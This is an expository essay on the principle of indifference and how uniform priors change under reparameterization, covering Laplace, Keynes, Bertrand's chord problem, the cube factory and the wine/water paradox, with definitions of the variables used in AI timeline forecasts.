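# The principle of indifference and the choice of variable: why uniform priors disagree, from Bertrand's chord to AI timelines

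## What the principle says and what a change of variable does to it

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing known favours one over another. Most people would use it to explain why a balanced die is fair. The principle can give conflicting probabilities when the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a length, a date or an amount of computation. People can express such a quantity in more than one way, and intervals that are equal in one form are usually unequal in another. This problem began as a puzzle for mathematicians and later appeared in climate science and biology. It now also affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can.

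### Laplace, Keynes and the die

The idea is older than its name. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, traces it to Jacob Bernoulli, who held in 1713 that every ball in an urn is equally likely to come out because there is no reason why one should come out more readily than another. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his account of probability on the same idea. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided the cases are equally possible, by which he meant cases we are "equally undecided about in regard to their existence".

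If someone knows nothing that favours any face of a die, the six faces are equally possible cases for them. The probability of rolling a one is therefore 1/6, and that of rolling an even number is 3/6. Two dice have 36 equally possible pairs, only one of which is a pair of ones, so the probability of rolling two ones is 1/36.

Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his version, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what a person knows, whenever that knowledge gives no reason to assert one rather than another.

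Keynes's wording addresses a circularity in Laplace's. According to *Interpretations of Probability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to say what being equally undecided about some cases could mean, other than giving them equal probability. Keynes appeals to reasons instead, but the entry expresses doubt that this removes the circularity entirely. People almost always have some evidence, and finding out whether it is balanced requires weighing it, which seems to call for probabilities again.

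People know a good deal about the die. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, observes that makers cut dice as near-perfect cubes and players roll them hard, and that these physical facts justify a probability of 1/6 for each face. The principle of indifference leaves out these facts and requires only that there be "no reason to favor" one face over another.

### Dividing the possibilities in two ways

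Keynes named the principle in a chapter largely devoted to its failures. One failure involves a book whose cover nobody has seen. The book is either red or not red, and with no reason to prefer either answer, the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. Norton notes that these three probabilities already sum to 3/2, but the colours are mutually exclusive, so the sum cannot exceed 1. Someone who has the same information about the book but divides the possibilities into four (red, black, blue, some other colour) gets 1/4 for red.

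A defender might answer that we do know something relevant, since we know that one cover cannot have two colours at once. Keynes replied that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. If it were enough to disqualify the principle, the principle would apply to almost nothing.

The same problem arises in examples that don't involve colours. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats Glenn Shafer's example of whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. The principle gives life a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets.

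An obvious repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as they will go and apply the principle only to the finest cases. Laplace did something close to this when he corrected d'Alembert on the probability of throwing heads at least once in two tosses of a coin. D'Alembert reasoned that a head on the first toss ends the game, so he counted three cases, two of them favourable, and got 2/3. Laplace answered that a head on the first toss stands for two finer cases, one for each possible result of the skipped second toss, so three cases in four are favourable and the probability is 3/4.

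Laplace was right about coins, but Norton argues that he was right because of how coins behave when people toss them. Two coins in a collector's display case may well show one head and one tail because the collector wants visitors to see both sides. Some sets of possibilities also have no finest division. Colours span a continuous band of wavelengths, roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, and any interval in the band can be split into smaller ones. If equal intervals of wavelength get equal probability, 400–500 and 600–700 nanometres each get a third. But light can be described just as well by its frequency, and on that scale the same two intervals are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide, so assigning probability evenly by frequency makes the first more than twice as probable as the second.

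Kass and Wasserman are fairly relaxed about the finite version of the problem. They write that in practice a scientist uses judgement to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the question at hand. That is a fair description of good practice, but it also means that the probabilities depend on the scientist's judgement, when the principle was supposed to derive them from ignorance.

### Why data do not always settle it

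A *prior* is a probability distribution held before considering a given body of evidence, and a *posterior* is the distribution that results from considering it. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true.

One of Laplace's examples shows the calculation. An urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either the urn is mixed or both balls are white, and Laplace gives these two hypotheses equal priors. A mixed urn produces two whites with probability 1/4 and an all-white urn does so with certainty, so the posteriors are 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white urn. The probability that a third draw is white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

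Keynes objected that, for any urn of unknown contents, one might equally well be indifferent about the colour of each ball. A mixed urn can then come about in two ways and an all-white urn in only one, so the mixed urn is twice as probable before any draws. After the same two draws, the posteriors are 1/3 for the mixed urn and 2/3 for the all-white urn, and the probability of a third white drops to 5/6. Keynes favoured the ball-by-ball assumption, but he thought the principle of indifference did not rule out either.

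More draws shrink the gap. After ten whites in a row, both assumptions give the next draw a probability above 0.999 of being white. More data generally reduces the influence of the prior in this way, so statisticians can often use a prior they would not defend. But Kass and Wasserman warn that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. That warning applies to an event that has never happened, for which the sample is about as small as it can be.

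### The change-of-variable rule

Laplace applied the principle to continuous ranges as well as finite lists. When an event's probability was unknown, he treated all values from zero to one alike, an assumption that leads to his rule of succession, which some forecasters now apply to AGI. Infinitely many values cannot all have the same positive probability, so probability has to be assigned to intervals. This is done with a *density*, a function p(x) whose area over an interval is the probability that x lies there. A *uniform prior* has a constant density, so intervals of equal length in x get equal probability.

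Now let y be some other variable that rises or falls steadily with x. The choice of x or y as the variable in which to express the unknown is the choice of *parameterization*. A small interval of x, of width dx, corresponds to a small interval of y, of width dy, and the two describe the same event, so they must hold the same probability. Dividing that probability by the new width gives the density for y:

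p_Y(y) = p_X(x) |dx/dy|

If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the interval from 0.10 to 0.11 holds 1% of the probability. Under y = x², that interval maps to 0.0100 to 0.0121, a width of only 0.0021, so the density of y there is nearly 5. The interval of x from 0.90 to 0.91 also holds 1%, but it maps to a width of 0.0181, so the density of y there is about 0.55. Since x = √y, the change-of-variable rule gives the density of y as dx/dy = 1/(2√y), which is highest near zero.

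The square y is below 1/4 exactly when x is below 1/2, so if x is uniform, this happens half the time. Someone who made y uniform instead would say it happens a quarter of the time. Both people claim to know nothing beyond the range from 0 to 1, yet one thinks the event is twice as probable as the other does.

Uniform priors disagree only when the change of variable stretches some parts of the range more than others. Going from miles to kilometres multiplies every interval by the same factor, and counting years from a different starting date leaves intervals unchanged, so a uniform density stays uniform in both cases. Bertrand's chord and the cube factory, the best-known puzzles about the principle, both involve uneven stretching. Kass and Wasserman point out that the Sirius example does too, because splitting "no life" into two cases is the finite counterpart of stretching one part of a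 scale. The plain uniform rule lacks *invariance*, the property of giving the same probabilities in every parameterization.

### Log-uniform and improper priors

Another common way of being even-handed is to give equal probability to equal ratios. A *log-uniform prior* is uniform over the logarithm of a quantity, so each factor of ten gets the same probability. Between a lower limit a and an upper limit b its density is 1/(x ln(b/a)), and the probability that x lies between c and d is

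ln(d/c) / ln(b/a)

Suppose a quantity lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000. A uniform prior on the quantity gives a probability of 9/999, less than 1%, that it is below 10. A uniform prior on its logarithm gives a probability of ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third.

The log-uniform prior gives two people the same answer when they use reciprocal variables, whereas a uniform prior may not. In an example Keynes borrowed from von Kries, the specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3, so its physical density, the reciprocal, lies between 1/3 and 1. If specific volume is uniform, the chance that it is below 2 is 1/2. If physical density is uniform, the chance of the same event is 3/4. A log-uniform prior on either variable gives ln 2 / ln 3, about 0.63, because taking a reciprocal only flips the sign of the logarithm. Raising the variable to a power doesn't create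 a disagreement either, but adding a constant does, because a log-uniform prior, unlike a uniform one, depends on where zero lies.

Both priors also need limits, because a constant density and a density proportional to 1/x each have infinite area over an endless range. Such a prior is called *improper*, and it yields probabilities only if the data make the posterior's total finite. Suppose an event with unknown yearly rate λ has not occurred in t years of watching. The likelihood of seeing nothing is e^(−λt). With a constant prior on λ, the posterior has a finite total and gives sensible answers. With a prior proportional to 1/λ, the total is still infinite, because so much of the weight is at rates near zero. Cutting the range off at some tiny rate makes the total finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the cutoff. Kass and Wasserman conclude from cases of this general kind that infinity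 is seldom the real source of the difficulty. A badly behaved posterior is a sign that the problem itself may be hard, and a very spread-out proper prior is likely to run into similar difficulties.

### What probability theory leaves open

The axioms of probability theory accept a uniform x or a uniform y equally well, so the disagreement between them is not a contradiction in the theory. Mathematicians have had trouble even stating the principle within the theory. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, argues that it has only ever been a heuristic there, and builds a larger system of inductive logic in which he says it can be stated rigorously and without paradox. Norton accepts that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, but denies that a probability distribution can always express that lack of preference. Other critics say an ignorant person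 should give a range of probabilities, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia grants that the principle still seems fine in ordinary cases, such as a prize behind one of three doors, where nobody worries about re-describing the doors.

AI forecasts depend on a handful of quantities, most of which have at least two natural descriptions, so these forecasts are not much like the case of the three doors.

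*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. It varies so widely that forecasters usually measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If today's algorithms reach the same result with a tenth of the operations needed in the base year, 10^25 FLOP today counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

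*Doubling time* is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The continuous *growth rate* is the quantity's proportional increase per unit of time, and equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. A doubling time of one year corresponds to a growth rate of 0.69 a year, and a doubling time of six months to 1.39 a year. Because doubling time and growth rate are reciprocals up to a constant, like specific volume and density, a forecaster's prior cannot be uniform over both.

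An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI that speeds up AI research drives capabilities far beyond the human level. A forecaster can describe its speed by how long it lasts or by how fast capabilities grow during it.

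Someone who claims to have no view about when AGI will arrive could spread probability evenly over calendar years, over the training compute it will take, or over the logarithm of that compute. Which variable should a uniform prior use to represent ignorance?

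## Bertrand's random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed his chord problem in the textbook *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). The problem starts with an equilateral triangle whose three corners lie on a circle. A chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is then drawn at random. Bertrand asked for the probability that the chord is shorter than a side of the triangle, though later writers ask for the probability that it is longer. He worked out the answer in three ways, using the principle of indifference each time, and got three different results.

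### Three calculations

If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle has length √3 and is 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²), so it is longer than a side exactly when r is less than 1/2.

Suppose first that the two ends of the chord are random points on the circumference. We can rotate the triangle so that one corner lies at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

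Someone could instead choose a radius at random, choose a random point on it, and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius at that point. The chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

A chord's midpoint also determines the chord, unless the midpoint is the centre. Suppose the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. The longer chords have their midpoints inside a concentric circle of radius 1/2, whose area is a quarter of the full circle's, so the probability is 1/4.

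These calculations make different variables uniform. The change-of-variable rule turns each one into a density for r, which makes them easy to compare.

| Chosen at random | Variable treated as uniform | Density of r from 0 to 1 | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints | Position along the circumference | 2 / (π√(1 − r²)) | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius | Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
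| A midpoint | Area inside the circle | 2r | 1/4 |

Deciding what to choose at random does not always determine which variable is uniform. If one end of the chord is fixed at the rightmost point of a circle of radius 1 and the other end's position is uniform along the circumference, the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3. If the other end's horizontal coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 instead, the probability is 1/4, because the chord is longer than a side only when that coordinate is below −1/2. Random Services, a website on probability, shows that r, the chord's distance from the centre, then has density 2r, just as it does with a random midpoint.

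### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

Bertrand concluded that his question was ill posed, and most later writers agreed. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, cited ten authors, of whom only Émile Borel preferred one answer, and he gave no proof. Richard von Mises held that such problems do not belong to probability theory. Jaynes, a physicist, thought this gave up too much. Physicists predict the viscosity of a gas from its density and energy, which do not determine how its molecules move. They use the principle of indifference to choose an assumption about that motion, and their predictions are correct.

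Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. He wanted the probability distribution that describes what a person knows from Bertrand's question alone. He required that someone with the same knowledge in two problems assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand had not specified the circle's size or position, or the direction from which an observer looks at it. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when any of these changes. He called this the method of *transformation groups*, where a transformation is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves the stated problem the same.

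Two observers facing different directions have the same problem, so rotating the circle cannot change the density of chord midpoints. The density can therefore depend only on distance from the centre. All of Bertrand's answers meet this condition.

**Scaling.** Draw a smaller circle inside the original one, with the same centre. Any straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, so the distribution for the large circle determines the distribution for the small one. But someone who sees only the small circle has the same problem on a different scale and must assign the same probabilities. Jaynes wrote these two conditions as an equation. In every solution, the probability that a chord of a circle of radius R lies within distance r of the centre has the form

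(r/R)^q

where q is a positive constant. Setting r to half of R gives 1/2 when q = 1 and 1/4 when q = 2. Random endpoints do not give a distribution of this form. If straws have uniformly distributed endpoints on a circle of radius 1, consider only those that also cross the inner circle of radius 1/2. The probability that they make a "longer" chord on the inner circle is about 0.48, when it should again be 1/3.

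Scaling removes Bertrand's random-endpoint solution but leaves q open, and different values of q give every answer between 0 and 1.

**Translation.** Sliding the circle a short way across the floor shifts the distances of parallel straws from its centre by the same amount. The density of these distances must be constant to keep its form under every such shift, so q must be 1 and the answer 1/2. The random-midpoint solution fails because it makes straws rare near the centre of the original circle, and a circle centred slightly to one side would not have the same shortage around its own centre.

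Jaynes noted that translation invariance alone determines the answer. He still had to check that this answer was also invariant under a change of scale. If it had not been, he would have concluded that the requirements conflicted and the problem had no solution.

Jaynes's argument starts from the assumption, which he stated openly, that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer. Henri Poincaré had already shown in 1912 that only one distribution of random lines is unchanged by rotations and translations of the plane. Jaynes conceded that nothing in Bertrand's wording requires random lines to have these symmetries, but he added the claim that anyone who expects a definite answer is committed to them.

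### Tossing straws

Jaynes also argued that real straws should follow his distribution, although he accepted that ignorance cannot make events happen equally often. A precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any pattern of chords on a given circle, but any pattern other than his would be different on a nearby circle. A person who cannot be sure of hitting the circle is not skilled enough to produce such differences consistently.

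Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested the predicted distribution of chord lengths by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten classes. The results matched the prediction, with a discrepancy that Jaynes called "embarrassingly low". With 128 tosses, the standard error on a proportion near 1/2 is about 0.04, so the test was large enough to distinguish 1/2 from 1/3 or 1/4 for straws tossed this way.

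*Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem* (2018) reports a later straw-tossing experiment and finds that the probability varies with the ratio of the circle's diameter to the straw's length. The value given by the principle of indifference appears only in the limit of infinitely long straws, which no experiment can reach. When the straw was about as long as the diameter, the experimenters had to reject many tosses, and their results departed systematically from the theory. The Duhem-Quine problem is that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the assumptions needed to apply it. Here these assumptions include the length of the straw and the rule for deciding which tosses count.

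### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

In the most direct reply to Jaynes, *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) accepts Jaynes's symmetries but denies that they lead to a single answer. Jaynes presented the straws as a test of an abstract calculation, but Drory argues that he had already used the behaviour of straws to decide what "unchanged by translation" meant. When the circle moves, the straw stays where it is and the midpoint of its chord changes. Moving the circle has a different effect under other ways of choosing a chord.

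Drory's first alternative uses a dart with a freely turning straw mounted on it. The thrower aims at the circle, then turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves, the straw has to turn to keep the dart at the midpoint, so the chord changes. The probabilities stay the same after the move only if the density of darts is the same everywhere in the circle, which makes q equal to 2 and the answer 1/4.

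Drory gets 1/3 by using a spinner. The experimenter spins a needle at the centre of the circle, walks in the direction it points as far as the circumference, spins again, and draws a line through that point in the new direction. Two angles therefore describe the chord. Changing the size of the circle does not affect the angles, and moving it beforehand makes no difference because the experimenter must know where it is before starting. Only the direction the experimenter faces at each spin can still vary. If this must not matter, both angles have to be uniformly distributed, and the probability of a longer chord is 1/3.

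Some people may feel that darts and spinners choose points and only then produce chords, while a straw gives a chord directly. Drory therefore devised another procedure in which a single object lands as the chord. He balanced a thin pointed stick, at least as long as the diameter, on a random point of the circumference and let it fall. Because the release point must stay on the circumference, the circle can be moved without disturbing the procedure only by rotating it about that point. The direction of the fall must then be uniform, which again gives 1/3.

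Drory tried it 700 times. The stick fell across the circle 363 times (51.8%), close to the expected half. In 123 of those cases (0.339), the chord was longer than the triangle's side. Drory acknowledged that a slight tilt in the stick could bias the results, which is why he made more attempts than Jaynes. Even so, 0.339 is about six standard errors below 1/2, which is good evidence that a physical procedure can give a different answer from tossing straws.

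In Jaynes's procedure, unlike the others, the straw can be thrown without regard to where the circle is. The dart's straw has to be turned to suit the circle, and the spinner and the stick both start from it. A defender of Jaynes could say that this independence is what it means to be ignorant of the circle's position. But Bertrand's wording does not require the line to come before the circle, and people who draw chords usually start with the circle.

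Drory also discusses a story by the philosopher Donald Gillies about a scientist, Mr K, who first thinks only of the random-midpoint solution. Mr K tests its predictions by tossing straws, finds that they fail, and eventually reaches Jaynes's answer. Drory points out that Mr K could just as well have used a different procedure and found that his predictions succeeded. Drory thinks the symmetries can still help a physicist find the right distribution once someone has specified how the chord is chosen, particularly when the procedure, like tossing straws, does not directly choose the variables in the calculation.

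### Several questions or one

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, asks what it would take for the problem to refute the principle. Calling a question ill posed can mean that it is too vague to answer until someone clarifies it, or that it is clear but has no unique solution, like a pair of simultaneous equations in which one repeats the other. The principle gives three probabilities for Bertrand's question. If the question is vague, that is no fault of the principle, but if it is clear, the principle should give only one.

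A defender of the principle can therefore try to show that Bertrand treated several questions as one and that the principle answers each correctly. Shackel calls this the *distinction strategy*. Or the defender can, like Jaynes, try to show that there is one question with one answer. Shackel calls this the *well-posing strategy*.

Louis Marinoff's *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994) is the standard example of the distinction strategy. Marinoff argues that "random" is imprecise because Bertrand did not specify the process that selects the chord. The principle gives a unique probability for each specified process, so the different answers no longer conflict. Bertrand seems to have seen the question in much the same way, but he concluded that the principle should be rejected when there are infinitely many possibilities.

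Shackel rejects both strategies. He takes the principle to be unrestricted, so that equal ignorance is enough to determine probabilities, and someone who must first learn how the chord was selected is relying on more than ignorance. He argues that the distinction strategy fails in general, not only in Marinoff's version. He also argues, against Jaynes, that tossing straws replaces Bertrand's problem with a restricted version of it. He sees no reason to expect any well-posing strategy to work, though he does not claim to have proved that none could.

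Shackel thinks a careful formulation can eliminate the random-midpoint solution, because the circle's centre is the midpoint of every diameter and so does not determine a single chord. Drory removes this minor obstacle by excluding diameters from the question, which leaves the answer of 1/4 unchanged because a single point has no area. Even without the random-midpoint solution, the other two answers would still conflict.

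### Averaging over every way of tossing

Shackel also considers applying indifference to the possible methods of choosing a chord. He calls this *metaindifference* and argues that it leads to a regress. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) defend a version of metaindifference in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*. They divide the problem into an "easy" part, saying what kind of object someone is choosing at random, and a "hard" part, saying what "at random" means for that object. The object could be a stick, a pair of pebbles marking the ends of a chord, or a pebble marking its midpoint.

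For the hard part, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi average over every possible way of tossing the object. With a stick, a way of tossing is a probability distribution for where the stick crosses the diameter perpendicular to it. Suppose this diameter has four equal cells. In the simplest ways of tossing, the stick lands only in certain cells and is equally likely to land in each of those. There are 15 such ways, one for each non-empty set of cells. The average over all 15 favours no cell, so each has a probability of 1/4. Sticks in the middle two cells make the longer chords, so the probability of a longer chord is 1/2. They prove that the average stays uniform with any number of cells, and they take the limit as the cells become infinitely narrow.

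The same method gives 1/3 for two pebbles and 1/4 for a midpoint. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi see no paradox, because these are different questions about different objects. If someone also chooses one of the three objects at random, the answer is the average of the three probabilities, 13/36. They say their approach avoids Shackel's regress because they specify the object before applying indifference to the ways of tossing it.

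The weak point is the division into equal cells, because the averaging favours no cell and so always returns a distribution that is uniform in whichever variable was used to make the cells equal. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi describe a stick by its direction and its distance across the circle, and cut that distance into equal lengths. If they had instead used the angle between the chord and the radius at one end, and cut that angle into equal parts, the same procedure would have given 1/3 for a stick. Averaging over all the ways of tossing still depends on a choice of variable, made at an earlier step where it is harder to notice.

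### Any answer from 0 to 1

Swanson reaches a different conclusion with his formal version of the principle, which requires probabilities to stay the same when an exchange of names leaves all the background assumptions unchanged. He applies it to a disc of unspecified size and position, with an inscribed equilateral triangle and a chord whose location has some probability distribution. Relabelling the regions of the disc as if it had been turned about its centre leaves these assumptions unchanged. The principle therefore requires only that the distribution of the chord's midpoint be the same in every direction from the centre.

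He then proves that for any number p from 0 to 1, some distribution satisfies the principle and makes p the probability of a longer chord. One such distribution puts a share p of the probability on midpoints less than half a radius from the centre and the rest on midpoints farther out, with both shares spread evenly around the circle. Rotation moves a midpoint around the centre without changing its distance from it, so the symmetry does not restrict p, and all three of Bertrand's answers are consistent with the principle.

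Swanson, like Bertrand, leaves the size and position of the circle open, but this gives him no further constraint because his chord belongs to one disc and can move with it. Jaynes got his constraints by having the same straw cross two different circles, which is an extra assumption about how chords arise. Swanson's theorem shows that his version of the principle does not supply this assumption, but not that the assumption is wrong.

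Swanson thinks the multiple answers are paradoxical only to someone who expects the principle to give a unique one. The defenders and Shackel disagree about that expectation. If the principle is supposed to apply without restriction, Bertrand's question looks like a counterexample, because people can understand it without knowing how anyone will draw the chord. If the principle applies only once someone has specified the procedure, the question is incomplete and therefore not a counterexample. But the principle is then much less useful to a person who knows nothing about the procedure, because it doesn't tell them which variable to choose.

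## The cube factory and the wine and water

A defender of the principle can say that Bertrand's three answers belong to three ways of drawing a chord, but that reply is harder to give when the rival variables are measurements of the same object. Van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The problem is to find the probability that a cube from this factory has an edge of at most 1 cm. A cube's edge, face area and volume each determine the other two.

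### Edge, face and volume

If edge length is uniform between 0 and 2 cm, the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. These are exactly the cubes with a face area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a range from 0 to 4, so a uniform face area gives 1/4. They are also exactly the cubes with a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a range from 0 to 8, so a uniform volume gives 1/8.

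If l is the edge length in centimetres, the change-of-variable rule gives l a density of 1/2 when edge length is uniform, l/2 when face area is uniform and 3l²/8 when volume is uniform. Someone who assumes a uniform area or volume therefore expects larger cubes than someone who assumes a uniform edge length. The median edge is 1 cm for uniform edge length, 1.41 cm for uniform area and 1.59 cm for uniform volume.

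November's *The Indifference Principle, Its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* quotes a version by the philosopher Alan Hájek, who adds that the fourth, fifth and higher powers of the edge could also be used. A uniform prior on the nth power gives a probability of (1/2)^n. Fractional powers work too (the square root gives 0.71), so the right choice of power can give any probability between 0 and 1. Few people need the fifth power of an edge, but edge length matters for stacking the cubes, area for painting them, and volume for buying the iron.

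Bertrand called his chord question badly posed. Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who says the same of this question has abandoned the principle of indifference, because the principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability problem.

### The log-uniform repair

One repair applies Jaynes's symmetry method to the unit of measurement. Edge lengths have a natural zero, so adding a constant to every edge changes the problem, but switching from centimetres to inches does not. Suppose that multiplying both ends of an interval by the same number must leave its weight unchanged. The intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 must then have equal weights, as must any other interval that spans a doubling. The only measure that meets this condition, apart from a constant multiplier, gives the interval from a to b a weight of ln b − ln a, which produces the log-uniform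 prior.

A probability under this prior is the ratio of two such weights. Raising the quantity to the power n multiplies both weights by n, so n cancels in the ratio. Taking the reciprocal is the case n = −1.

Suppose the factory's edges lie between 0.5 and 2 cm. The probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is then:

| Variable | Range | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.5 to 2 cm | 1/3 | ln 2 / ln 4 = 1/2 |
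| Face area | 0.25 to 4 cm² | 1/5 | ln 4 / ln 16 = 1/2 |
| Volume | 0.125 to 8 cm³ | 1/9 | ln 8 / ln 64 = 1/2 |

Van Fraassen counts this kind of agreement as a real success and gives another example from the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, who asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines would cross one. When the lines are two needle lengths apart, assuming a uniform distribution for the needle's angle gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Assuming instead a uniform distribution for the position of the needle's tip, measured at right angles to the lines, gives 1/4. If the ruled floor is turned, the distribution for the angle stays uniform but the one for the tip's position does not, so the symmetry favours 1/π. People who dropped needles got frequencies close to that.

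For the cubes, however, the repair required changing the question. Van Fraassen's factory has no smallest cube, and the log-uniform prior gives infinite weight to any interval that reaches down to zero. The lower limit of 0.5 cm was added to avoid this, and the answer depends on it. If the smallest edge is 0.1 cm, the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm rises from 0.50 to 0.77. If the smallest edge is 0.01 cm, the probability is 0.87, and it approaches 1 as the limit approaches zero. A uniform prior on the edge would give 0.47 and 0.50 for the same two limits. Two people who agree on the log-uniform prior can therefore still disagree considerably about the probability if they assume different lower limits. They could find out how small a cube the machines can make, but then they would be relying on knowledge of the factory.

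Adding a constant also changes the answer. Suppose the factory ships each cube in a box 1 cm wider than the cube. Boxes are then between 1.5 and 3 cm wide, and a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm exactly when its box is at most 2 cm wide. A log-uniform prior on box width gives this a probability of ln(2/1.5) / ln 2, or about 0.42, compared with 0.50 from the log-uniform prior on edges. A defender of the log-uniform prior can reasonably answer that edge length is the better variable, because a cube can shrink towards nothing while its box always stays more than 1 cm wide. The choice is harder for some other pairs of variables.

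### The ratio and the share

In 1928 Richard von Mises described a glass that contains between one and two times as much water as wine. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 1 and 2, it is equally likely to be above or below 3/2. If the ratio of wine to water is uniform between 1/2 and 1, it is equally likely to be above or below 3/4, which corresponds to a water-to-wine ratio of 4/3. The two assumptions therefore give different medians for the mixture.

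Jeffrey Mikkelson, in *Dissolving the wine/water paradox* (2004), used a wider range, with the ratio of wine to water between 1/3 and 3, and asked how probable it is that the ratio is at most 2. If this ratio is uniform, the probability is (2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3), or 5/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and the same event occurs when it is at least 1/2. If this inverse ratio is uniform, the probability is (3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3), or 15/16.

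A log-uniform prior on either ratio gives ln 6 / ln 9, about 0.815, so the two ratios no longer conflict. But people also describe a mixture by each liquid's share of the total. Because the shares of wine and water add up to 1, a log-uniform prior on a share conflicts with one on a ratio, and the extra centimetre of box causes the same kind of conflict.

Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing that log-uniform priors on different variables can disagree. In van Fraassen's example, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, with at least 1 of wine and at least 1 of water, and he asks for the probability that at least 5 are water. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and a log-uniform prior on it gives 1/2. Water's share of the total lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and a log-uniform prior on that share gives ln(0.9/0.5) / ln 9, or 0.267. A log-uniform prior on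 wine's share gives 0.733.

Van Fraassen headed this part of the chapter "Pyrrhic Victory and Ultimate Defeat". Converting water's share into the ratio of wine to water requires subtracting the share from 1, which stops a log-uniform prior from being log-uniform, and then dividing by the share, which stops a uniform prior from being uniform. The proof that had made the repair attractive now counts against it, because if indifference to the unit allows only the log-uniform prior, a defender cannot look for another that suits both the ratio and the share.

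A defender might refuse to apply the log-uniform prior to shares. A share cannot exceed 1, while a ratio can be any positive number, so multiplication by a constant is a more natural symmetry for the ratio. This is a fair point, but the cubes had an upper limit too. Van Fraassen also argues that the cubic centimetre is as arbitrary for the liquid as the centimetre is for the cubes, and water's share of a 10-cubic-centimetre glass is its volume in units of 10 cubic centimetres. To prefer the ratio, the defender has to decide which description shows the relevant symmetry. Van Fraassen regards this decision as a substantive assumption about the world, which may be false. He adds that even an unambiguous principle could not guarantee that its probabilities would match actual frequencies.

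November thinks the principle's validity is still undecided. He describes a mathematical version of it as a set of constraints on the probabilities that people assign under different descriptions of the same events, and says nobody has proved either that a suitable set exists or that it cannot. Milne's example doesn't rule out such a set, because it defeats only one way of choosing a prior, but defenders of the principle still have no rule to use.

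For cases of complete ignorance, Norton replaces probabilities with a single degree of support, which he gives to every outcome that logic neither guarantees nor rules out. "The edge is at most 1 cm" and "the edge is at most 1.9 cm" have the same support, as does any statement about area or volume that is neither certain nor impossible. Changing the variable can therefore no longer cause a contradiction. However, these degrees of support do not add up as probabilities do, so a customer cannot use them to calculate how many small cubes to expect.

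### Amounts before ratios

In reply to the paradox, Mikkelson argued that the amounts of wine and water are the basic quantities and their ratio derives from them, so the principle of indifference should apply to the amounts.

Suppose the glass holds 12 centilitres. If the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3, the glass contains between 3 and 9 centilitres of wine. The ratio is at most 2 when there are at most 8 centilitres of wine, so a uniform prior on the amount of wine gives this a probability of 5/6. A uniform prior on the amount of water also gives 5/6, because the water lies between 3 and 9 centilitres and the ratio is at most 2 when there are at least 4. Any other fixed total gives the same result.

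Mikkelson's proposal has a clear advantage over von Mises's pair of assumptions because it treats the two liquids alike. The liquids differ only in name in the question, so there should be an even chance that the glass contains more water than wine. A uniform wine-to-water ratio makes that chance 1/4, and a uniform water-to-wine ratio makes it 3/4. However, other proposals also treat the liquids alike.

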